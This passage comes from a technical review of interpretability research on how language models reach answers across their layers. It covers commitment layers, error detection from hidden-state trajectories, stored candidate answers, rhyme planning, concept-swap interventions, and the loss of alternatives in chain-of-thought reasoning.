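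The researchers propose that the model performs a series of tasks, first determining the top token, then the runner-up, and so on. As evidence, they trained a classifier that could tell from a hidden state which rank the model was working on 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. They also copied states between two positions in a text where the model made the same final prediction but settled on it at very different depths. States from the early-settling position often made the other position settle at once if they were taken at or after the commitment layer, but almost never if they were taken before it. However, the copying result could occur without a series of tasks, because a state copied after the commitment layer already has the winning token in first place.

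The same order appeared, more weakly, in a GPT2-XL with random weights. The score was 0.082, meaning about 54 percent of pairs were in that order, and the classifier reached 86 percent accuracy against a chance level of 33 percent. An untrained network has no information about cities and no candidate answers to compare, so the order in which places settle is not evidence of deliberation.

Part of the order follows from how rankings work. Suppose Lyon, Geneva and Turin rank first, second and third. Geneva overtaking Lyon changes both first and second place, while Turin overtaking Geneva leaves first place unchanged. Second place can therefore settle before first only in unusual cases, such as when Lyon and Turin swap places and Geneva stays second. Scores further down a ranking also tend to be closer together, so small updates reorder them more easily. Lioubashevski and colleagues did not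 identify which components of the network produce the effect.

In the trained model, when the top prediction was wrong, the second-ranked token was more likely to be the actual next word if it had settled early. It was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it was decided only in the last layer. This may be only because runners-up that settle early also tend to have a higher final probability, which the comparison did not control for.

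### Right and wrong answers settle at similar depths

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, directly tested whether uncertainty changes a model's path through the layers. They gave questions from 11 multiple-choice datasets to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. After each layer, they converted the tuned lens's scores for the answer labels alone into probabilities. They treated wrong answers as the uncertain cases, reasoning that a model lacks knowledge if it picks a wrong option when the right one is listed. For each model, they then averaged the probability of the final answer at each layer over all questions, separately for right and wrong answers.

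In every model, the probability curves for right and wrong answers rose abruptly at the same layers, but the curve for wrong answers levelled off lower. The two groups therefore differed more in how probable the answer became than in the layer at which it became the top candidate. The commitment layers of right and wrong answers also clustered at the same depths.

Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. The researchers calculated the correlation between being wrong and the commitment layer for 85 combinations of model and dataset, counting some datasets in several versions. They report in the text that 97 percent of the correlations were positive and 80 percent were below 0.3. Their table shows a somewhat stronger relationship: 81 of the 85 are positive (95 percent) and 58 are below 0.3 (68 percent), with a median of about 0.25 and a maximum of 0.48. If half the answers were wrong,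 and the commitment layers for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the median would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64, which is better than chance but too weak to judge single answers by.

The correlation may also provide no information beyond the output probabilities. If two options end up with nearly equal scores, a small update in a late layer can swap them, so a narrow final margin tends to accompany late commitment. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the commitment layer predicts errors after accounting for the final probability. Late settling may also have a cause other than doubt. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) treats it as a sign of extra computation and measures reasoning effort by the share of generated tokens whose readout comes close to the final distribution only in the late layers.

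Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may adapt their processing more to uncertainty, because the gap in commitment layer between wrong and right answers was larger on datasets where a model did well. This trend was significant for two of the five models and borderline for a third, but the two largest models showed no trend. The analysis also compared datasets within each model, rather than weaker models with stronger ones.

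Lucky guesses could produce the same trend. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or picks at random. If it knows 20 percent of the answers in a dataset, it will guess about another 20 percent correctly, so half of its right answers are guesses. If it knows 80 percent, only about 6 percent of its right answers are guesses. Any difference between knowing and guessing will therefore look larger on the easier dataset when right answers are compared with wrong ones, even if the difference is the same on both.

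### What wrong answers, letters and averages can hide

The same mixing affects the main result, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions. The base version of Mistral-7B gave 97 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, while the instruction-tuned version gave 1,366. Four of the five models in the study by Kim and colleagues had been tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, so their wrong answers may include many confident ones. If so, the averaged curves understate the difference in processing when the models are unsure. Grouping questions by how much the sampled answers vary would be a cleaner test of uncertainty.

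Output probabilities give no warning when a model is confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues compared right and wrong free-form answers that had all reached a probability of 0.95. In Mistral-7B, both kinds settled between layers 27 and 31 of 32, along closely overlapping paths. The researchers conclude that the trajectory contains no early warning signal, but their result covers only what the logit lens shows about when the model commits to an answer and how the leading token's margin grows. The lens is least reliable in the early layers, where a warning would be most useful.

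Multiple-choice letters raise a different problem, because a model may settle on Geneva first and only later match it to option B. A lens restricted to letters would show only the second step. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to find the layer at which the rank of the eventual answer letter improves most sharply. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets, even though final accuracy ranged from 86 percent on commonsense questions to 41 percent on graduate-level ones. It stayed at layer 25 after fine-tuning, with three or five options instead of four, and with numbers as labels. In Mistral-7B it was always layer 20, well before the layers at which Huang and colleagues saw free-form answers settle. The two studies measure settling differently, but the contrast suggests that much of the timing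 depends on the answer format. If the model always chooses the label at the same depth, right and wrong answers will rise in rank at the same layer, whatever happened earlier.

Outside multiple choice, wrong answers don't reliably need more layers. Gupta and colleagues found that when a model recalled a fact correctly, the first token of a long answer needed more layers on average than a single-token answer. That difference disappeared for wrongly recalled facts, and they suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort. The comparison for wrong answers is less reliable, though, because they had to use another language model to identify which wrong outputs were attempts at a fact and where each one ended.

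Averaging can also hide differences between individual questions. Suppose the model's probability for its eventual answer jumps at layer 20 on every correct question, and at layer 18 or 22 equally often on incorrect ones. The average jump is at layer 20 in both groups, even though no incorrect question has a jump there. An average curve also can't show how many times the top answer changed. The commitment layer is defined for each question separately, but it records only the last change. If Lyon is the top answer from layer 5 onward except at layer 28, the commitment layer is the same as if Lyon first became the top answer at layer 29.

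Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, had models answer questions from a set of documents and counted the layers between the point where the correct token first ranked first and the point where it stayed there. When the relevant document was in the middle of the set, where accuracy was lowest, the correct token first reached the top rank at a similar depth but took more layers to become stable. This is modest evidence that wavering can reflect difficulty. The measurement covers only answers that ended up correct, so it can't show whether wavering predicts mistakes.

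### When the middle layers were more accurate than the output

In an older result, models seemed to reach the correct answer in their middle layers and lose it in later ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with the labels systematically swapped, for instance calling every positive review negative. They used the logit lens to read the model's answer to a new case at each layer. Accuracy was about the same as with correct examples until a critical layer, around layer 13 or 14 in GPT-J, and was lower after it. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy with swapped labels was 37.4 percent, but it rose to 47.7 percent when the researchers removed all layers after layer 16. With correct examples, the same cut lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.0 percent.

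Removing only the late attention heads, the parts of an attention step that each select information from earlier positions, helped almost as much as removing the late layers. The researchers identified five heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Disabling those five closed an average of 39 percent of the accuracy gap between examples with correct labels and examples with swapped labels. The late drop in accuracy was therefore caused by the prompt, since the final answer followed the pattern of the examples even though it described the review incorrectly.

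*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this reading with a related task, off-by-one addition, in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 set the pattern. It argues that models handle both tasks in two steps, with the second building on the result of the first. On this account, the true label in the middle layers is an intermediate result that the model needs to produce the swapped one, so its replacement indicates neither doubt nor a general tendency for late layers to corrupt good answers.

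Later tests on ordinary questions support the same conclusion. The decoding method DoLa assumes that facts emerge in late layers, so it favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On questions with one correct option, accuracy rose from 26 to 32 percent for the original Llama 7B and from 23 to 26 percent for Pythia. It was unchanged for five models and fell for three. In the models the paper plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens started to rise at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one does little to separate them. Huang and colleagues likewise found that in confident errors the correct answer's token ranked far down the vocabulary, which gives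 no sign that the late layers had discarded a correct answer.

### Measuring the updates instead of the leading token

A lens readout compresses each hidden state into a few token probabilities, and two trajectories with identical readouts may still differ in other ways. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, found useful differences of this kind. They recorded the vector $m_k$ that the feed-forward step in each layer $k$ adds at the answer position, and described the path these vectors trace with eleven geometric features. Some measure the size of each update, and others whether it points the same way as the previous update or towards the path's endpoint. One measures how direct the path is up to layer $\ell$:

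$$\text{coherence}_\ell = \frac{\left\|\sum_{k\le \ell} m_k\right\|}{\sum_{k\le \ell}\|m_k\|}$$

Coherence is 1 if all the updates point in the same direction and close to 0 if they cancel out. For example, updates of (3, 0) and (0, 4) form a path of length 7 that ends a distance of 5 from the start, so their coherence is 5/7, or about 0.71.

The researchers trained a sparse linear probe to predict errors from these features and the output probability of the chosen option. They tested it on nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and five multiple-choice datasets. They measured the error rate among the answers left after rejecting the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. The probe beat the output probability alone in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. On a broad exam benchmark, it reduced the averaged error rate from 50.5 to 28.7 percent for Llama-3.2-3B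 and from 7.3 to 5.3 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. The path features alone still beat the output probability in 35 combinations.

This is the best evidence that the path contains information about errors that the output probability lacks, and it is compatible with the result of Kim and colleagues. The answer letters can become the most probable tokens at the same layer on right and wrong answers while the updates that raise them differ in size and direction. But the differences that help detect errors vary from task to task. For Qwen2.5-14B, errors on a summarisation dataset came with large updates near the end of the network, whereas errors on a reading-comprehension dataset came with sideways drift around the middle. For each model, the probe learned such patterns from 8,000 labelled questions per dataset, while the output probability needed none. On a dataset left out of training, probes beat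 the output probability in only some cases.

The model's path through the layers can help detect errors if someone has already graded thousands of its answers to the same kind of question. Without those grades, no known path shape reliably marks an uncertain answer, and settling on an answer only in the late layers is too weak a sign to use on its own.

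## Are several candidates stored at once, and does the model use them?

Tracking the leading candidate through the layers shows which answer ends up ranked first and at which layer, but not what happens to the other candidates. The easiest way to look for a second answer is to ask questions that have more than one answer.

### Questions with several right answers

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. A model could avoid repeating itself by recalling only answers it hasn't listed yet, or by recalling all the answers every time and then suppressing the ones already in the text.

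To tell these apart, the researchers applied the logit lens to the vector that each attention and feed-forward step adds to the residual stream at the last token, instead of to the running total. A positive score for "Lyon" means the step makes Lyon more likely, and a negative score means it makes Lyon less likely. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the subject's own name, such as "France". From there on, the feed-forward steps raised all three answers, including any the model had already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the listed answers, and the feed-forward scores for those answers fell at the same depth. So after "1. Paris 2.", the model first promotes Paris along with the other cities and then suppresses it.

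Two further tests traced these effects to particular words in the prompt. An attention update is a weighted sum of vectors fetched from earlier tokens, so the researchers could examine the part that came from "France" or "Paris" separately. The part from "France" promoted the country's name in the middle layers, and the part from "Paris" suppressed Paris in the late layers. Feed-forward steps don't fetch anything from other tokens, so the researchers instead blocked the last token's attention to a chosen word in every layer and measured how the feed-forward updates changed. Blocking "France" reduced their support for all three cities. Blocking "Paris" made them suppress Paris less, but it also reduced their support for the cities not yet listed. So the model uses a listed answer both to avoid repeating it and to help recall the next one.

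These tests measured changes inside the network. To measure effects on the output, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject or to the earlier answers, then restored the original attention or feed-forward outputs at selected places. At the most effective places, this raised the probability of the expected answer by about 0.55 or more. Attention heads that often promoted one of these words also tended to suppress one, so promotion and suppression were not neatly divided between heads.

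This is good evidence that a model can compute several answers in one pass, because the updates already support the second and third cities before the model has written the first. It is weaker evidence about how the model uses each one. The interventions disabled whole words of the prompt rather than the representation of a single candidate, so they don't show that the model lists Lyon second because it had promoted Lyon earlier. The researchers also tracked only the subject and the three answers the model went on to give, so their results would have looked the same if a feed-forward step had promoted every French city, or every large European one.

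The analysis also included only lists in which all three answers were right, which for Llama meant 73 percent of countries but only about 14 percent of artists and actors. Models therefore use this mechanism when they know the answers. Paris and Lyon both belong on the list, so they are not competing answers, and promoting both does not show that the model is uncertain.

### Questions with one right answer

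*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses a set of 2,256 facts with only 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. The set covers eight question types, including "In which city was X born?", which makes the candidate answers compete. Because each answer recurs, Rana could check whether different questions with the same answer lead to similar hidden states. Rana tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B.

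For each answer $a$ and each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over the set $Q_a$ of training questions to which the model had given that answer, rightly or wrongly:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a} h_q$$

This average is the answer centroid. Readability is the share of test questions whose state lies nearest the centroid of the answer the model gave. The test questions are all about other people and places. Each state is compared only with centroids of the same kind, so a country question has 24 candidates and chance is about 4 percent. Rana rescaled the states before measuring distances so that a few dimensions with very large values would not dominate.

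In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rose from 32 percent at layer 14 to 71 percent at layer 15. The other three models showed a similar jump at a single layer, between 62 and 71 percent of the way through the network, and readability peaked at 86 to 94 percent. A control using only the question's spelling reached 11 to 18 percent. Centroids built from one type of question also worked on others. For example, a country's centroid from citizenship questions identified the same country in questions about films. Deleting the unembedding directions of all the answer names made almost no difference. The centroids follow the model's answers rather than the true ones. Late in the network, centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer for only 61 to 75 percent of questions.

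Rana then tested whether the models use this position. For a question that the model had answered wrongly, the intervention shifted the state by the difference between two centroids:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Suppose the centroids of Lyon and Geneva are (4, 1) and (1, 3), and the state for a question about X is (4.5, 0.5), so the model answers Lyon. If the right answer is Geneva, the move adds (−3, 2) and gives (1.5, 2.5). The state is now as close to Geneva's centroid as it was to Lyon's, and whatever else was particular to the question is unchanged. (These numbers are invented.)

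At 90 percent of the network's depth, moves to the correct centroid produced the correct answer for 83 to 97 percent of the wrongly answered questions, depending on the model. Random moves of the same length did so for 2 to 4 percent. Before the jump in readability, moves to the correct centroid worked at most 1 percent of the time.

Rana supplied the right answer by choosing where to move the state, so the high success rate does not mean that the models already held that answer as an alternative. Moves towards a randomly chosen third answer worked almost as well, producing that answer in 82 to 95 percent of cases. The experiment shows that later layers use the state's position to determine the reply, but not that they use the runner-up.

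Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because the late moves were 42 to 49 percent as long as the state and close enough to the output that they could have written the answer in directly. Comparing results before and after the jump is more informative. At the last depth tested before the jump, moves of 5 to 8 percent of the state's length almost never worked. At the first depth tested at or after it, moves of similar size corrected 4 to 16 percent of wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, even moves of 44 percent before the jump did no better than random ones. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last token only at the jump and overwrite anything added earlier, but did not test this. That explanation would fit the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues in which replacing the state at "Russia" stopped affecting the answer once later tokens had received the information.

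### When the right answer comes second

Some of the wrong answers do suggest a second candidate. Rana called a wrong answer a near miss if, when the same question was multiple choice, the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings, and a gap in knowledge otherwise. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest to the state in near misses, while its median rank in gaps was between 4 and 8.

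Rana compared how well three scores separated near misses from gaps. The first is the centroid rank just described. The second, the output rank, orders the same candidates by the model's final probabilities for their first tokens. The third, confidence, is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's reply.

| Model | Near misses among wrong answers | AUROC, centroid rank | AUROC, output rank | AUROC, confidence |
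|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The hidden states thus gave about as much information as the output, and slightly less in three of the four models. The final probabilities could also have shown whether Geneva was a close second. Rana compared the two ranks but didn't combine them, so the centroid rank might still add information, though these results don't show that it does. It is unsurprising that both ranks beat confidence, because they measure where the right answer stood, while confidence measures the probability the model gave its own wrong reply. Calculating either rank requires knowing the right answer, so neither could warn a user that a reply is wrong.

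The right centroid may be close for a reason that involves no second candidate. If the centroids of similar answers lie close together, a state near Chile's centroid will also be near Argentina's, whether or not the model retrieved anything about Argentina. In the multiple-choice test, a model guessing independently each time would pick the right option in at least three of the four orderings for 5 percent of questions, close to the 6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Luck can't explain the much higher shares for the larger models, but seeing the options may help a model recall a fact that played no part in its first answer.

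### Multiple choice: the content first, then the letter

In multiple choice, the prompt supplies the candidates, so the model only has to evaluate them. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B carry out this evaluation. They used 2,365 elementary and middle-school science questions and a simple colour-copying task ("This object is white. What color is this object?").

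They first trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was right. The probe worked well from the middle layers on. Without retraining, it also identified the right option perfectly on the colour task in the middle and late layers. The hidden state after option A can contain information only from the text up to that point, so the model must evaluate option A before it has read option B.

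A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose, using the line break after the last option, before the words "Answer: (". To test whether the probe was detecting the option or its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. At the line break, the probe still identified the position of the chosen option but failed to predict its new letter. Just before the answer, it predicted the new letter but failed to identify the position. The model therefore seems to choose Geneva first and work out later that Geneva is option B.

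In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) traced the choice of answer letter to attention in a few middle layers. After those layers, a small set of attention heads raised the chosen letter's probability. This may explain the fixed layer that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found for answer letters.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the models use the information that the probes read. They ran each model on two versions of a question whose right answers had different letters, and copied part of the hidden state from the first run into the second. They measured how much this restored the first run's score for its answer letter, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full restoration). Copying the directions that the winner probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the bracket just before the letter. So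 the probe can read the winner as early as the line break, but that early signal does not control the answer by itself.

The scores of individual options did have an effect. Copying only the direction read by the first probe, from each option to the option with the same letter in the other version, restored 0.75 to 0.87 of the difference in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. Copying between options with the same content restored almost nothing or moved the score slightly the wrong way. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation may be that the right content already scores high in both versions, so copying its score from one version to the other should change little. Matching by letter puts that high score on a wrong option, and the model's choice shifts towards it.

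On that reading, this is some of the best evidence that a model uses information about rival answers, since raising a losing answer's score changes which one the model chooses. But the scores belong to different token positions and the prompt supplied the candidates, so the result does not show that a single hidden state contains several answers the model recalled itself.

### Rival rhymes and rival diagnoses

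The clearest examples of a model producing its own alternatives come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the model's feed-forward outputs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features contributed to an output, then tested the resulting hypothesis by changing those features in the original model.

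In one test, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. A similar edit to the planned words worked only at the line break.

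A model that held two candidates and used the stronger one would be expected to produce this pattern. But the pattern doesn't prove that the stored "habit" caused the new ending, because a model that has lost one rhyme could find a new one. In a more systematic test of the planning site, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. This shows that the model uses a planned word if one is present, but the injected word was not a rival that the model had come up with itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

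The medical example is closer to the uncertainty that matters in practice. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, upper abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active, and features for gallbladder and bile-duct problems were active more weakly. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested checking for decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct problem.

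Here the model produced two competing explanations of the same facts, and suppressing one shifted the answer toward the other. However, this is a single textbook case, and the experiment set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a stronger edit than deleting them. The result also doesn't show that the model weighed the two diagnoses by their likelihood. In another case, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish two heart conditions whose features were both active, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether it chose the question for that reason. They report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from those successes.

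Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on a closed model, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a simpler test in *What's the Plan?* and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines that called for each of two rhyme sounds, then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages at a single token. The second line then ended in the new sound about as often as the model normally rhymes. Steering also changed earlier words in the line. Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In a parallel test with questions, steering changed both the noun in the answer and the "a" or "an" before it.

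Other researchers found less planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme in advance but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. The findings may differ partly because the teams intervened at different places. The steering by Maar and colleagues worked consistently at the last word of the first line, whose sound the model has to match whether or not it plans. Changing that word's state could change which sound the model looks up later, without any plan at the line break. However, the steering also changed words in the middle of the second line, which suggests that some planning occurs.

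None of these follow-up studies tests whether a model holds several candidate words at once. A state that encodes "must rhyme with light" narrows the choice to a set of words, but it need not encode "night", "bright" and "fight" as separate candidates. The evidence for separate candidates is still the handful of examples from Haiku.

### Swapping words, and how many fit

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes many more interventions, all using the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped a state's components along the lens directions for two words and left everything else unchanged.

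In the simplest test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens readout just before the answer, and swapping it with "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five outputs 88 percent of the time. The researchers chose new words that were not among the model's ten most likely answers, so this too shows only that a model will use a word that someone inserts, not that it already held the word as an alternative. They also compared how the lens and the model's output ranked ten candidates per category. The rankings were usually highly correlated, and more so towards the end of the network. At this position, the lens therefore shows runners-up, but they are much the same as those in the output probabilities.

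Swapping unspoken intermediate steps is a better test of whether the model uses a hidden word. For a question about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, swapping the hidden word "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swapped word probably did not just carry the new answer with it, because swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. But these swaps don't show whether the model uses competing candidate answers, since "spider" is a step towards 8 rather than an alternative to it.

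When two options did compete, the readout usually favoured one. In one test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B and learned whether the last choice had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt named both strategies, repeating the last choice and switching, but only the one that fitted the outcome appeared strongly in the readout. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice.

A more artificial experiment blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From 38 percent of the network's depth onward, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other when the proportions crossed a threshold. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the hidden state favoured one country on most individual prompts. This suggests that some kinds of ambiguity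 disappear well before the output, although the experiment tested the identity of an input word rather than an answer, and real text never contains such blends.

The model also seems able to hold only a limited number of unrelated words at once. Gurnee and colleagues gave it lists of 80 words and, after each comma, checked which ones ranked in the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in at least one of the layers examined, and only one or two appeared in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals the model had not yet read.

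For the question about X's birthplace, this second result is a reason not to count each city in a readout as a separate candidate. Lyon, Geneva and Turin could all appear because the state encodes something general, such as "a city near the western Alps", without the model having retrieved three possible birthplaces. The researchers explain the animal lists similarly, saying that the model represents the category through the words that belong to it. The limit on unrelated words matters less for rival answers, since these are nearly always of the same kind.

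### How the results bear on the four claims

The table gives each result a grade for whether several candidates can be read from the model before it produces its output, whether the model uses them, and whether it has a separate signal of correctness and can report it.

| Evidence | Readable | Used | Separate | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists (Yan and Jia) | Yes, for the answers the model goes on to give | Likely, but no test of single candidates | Not tested | Not tested |
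| Answer centroids (Rana) | Suggestive, in near misses | The leading answer is; the runner-up is untested | No advantage over output rank | Not tested |
| Multiple choice (Wong and colleagues) | Yes, at separate token positions | Yes, for the scores of individual options | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rhymes and diagnoses (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes, in selected examples | Yes, in a few cases | Not tested | Not tested |
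| Word swaps (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes, but related words may stand for a category | Yes, for single hidden concepts | Candidate ranking largely follows the output | Injected words only |

In the experiment behind the entry on injected words, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question, the model named that word in most trials. A model can therefore sometimes name a hidden concept when asked, but this doesn't show that it can report that Geneva was a close second or that Lyon has a 60 percent chance of being right.

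For the second claim, none of these experiments deleted only the weaker of two answers that a model had recalled by itself. The diagnosis experiment comes closest, but it deleted the stronger one.

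## Do alternatives survive from one reasoning step to the next?

Models often need many tokens to work out harder questions. They usually do this in a chain of thought, writing intermediate steps and reading them back as input. The decoding rule picks one token at each position, so a model that could continue in two ways writes down only one.

Suppose that, partway through its reasoning, a model gives Lyon a probability of 0.6 and Geneva 0.4, then samples Lyon. The next position starts from Lyon's embedding, the vector stored for that word, which is the same whether Lyon had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes sampling a token as a lossy compression of the reasoning. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers.

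Geneva may still survive, because later positions can attend to earlier hidden states. But attention in each layer reads only what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so no later step reads the output of the last layer, which determined the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Any information about Geneva that survives must come from lower layers. The model can also retrieve Geneva again, since the question is still in the text, so finding Geneva in a hidden state after "Lyon" doesn't show that the model kept it.

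### Tracking every possible cause

Training can favor encoding alternatives that make no difference to the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues illustrate this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) with a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, in an endless loop. The source has three hidden states, one for each place in the loop, and an observer who starts watching at an unknown place gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer then sees 1 followed by 0. Either the 1 was the fixed digit and the 0 was random, or the 1 was random and the 0 started a new loop. These are equally likely, so the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as at the start. But the observer now knows that the next two digits can't both be 0, which was possible before.

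An ideal observer updates its belief with Bayes' rule after each token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of probabilities over hidden states. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of sources like this one, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the ideal observer's probabilities. For a source with three hidden states, the observer's beliefs form a fractal, which the map recovered from the model's 64-dimensional final states. The fractal vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input. Another source has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. For that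 source, distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) but not between next-token predictions (0.31). The representations preserved distinctions that the next prediction didn't need, but these were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain them.

These sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the representation to update its beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* extends the finding to pretrained models that read such sequences in a prompt. In both cases, the alternatives are possible causes of text the model did not write. A model's own unwritten answers differ because once it has written "Lyon", the later text is usually about Lyon.

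### Predicting the answers a model did not write

A single word can change the final answer a chain of thought reaches. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) identified single tokens at which GPT-3.5 suddenly went from low to high confidence in a final answer. The researchers took one written solution and, at each token, substituted the likely alternatives, let the model finish many times from there, and recorded how often each final answer came up. This gives an outcome distribution for every position, but it takes millions of tokens per solution.

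Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to read the same distribution from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on ten algebra problems and measured the KL divergence between the predicted and actual outcome distributions at token positions left out of training. The best probes reached 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Another capable model could get much of this information from the text alone, so the researchers also trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct as it read the same text. Those probes did worse, at 0.19, so Llama's states seem to contain information about its possible endings that the text does not.

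The difference is suggestive, but Gemma is a smaller model and may encode the algebra less well. Zur and colleagues also held out token positions rather than whole problems. Neighbouring positions in a solution tend to have similar states and outcome distributions, so a probe could do well by interpolating between them.

In a separate test on four problems, the researchers tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer by adding a vector to its hidden states. In one problem, the model was about to state whether a bookseller had made a 3 percent profit (the right answer) or a 3 percent loss. Steering towards "profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never after that. Across the four problems, steering success correlated with the probability the model already gave the target answer (0.64 on average). Steering towards an answer is thus easier while the model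 still has some chance of reaching it. This doesn't show that the model keeps the answer available after writing something else, and the sudden drop at "loss" suggests that, in practice, it doesn't.

### Passing on a vector instead of a word

If writing a word discards the alternatives, one remedy is not to write it. In latent reasoning, the model passes a vector from one step to the next and turns only the final answer into text. Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. It requires training, in stages that replace more and more of the written steps with vectors. Soft Thinking, by Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. It averages the embeddings of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

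$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\,e_k$$

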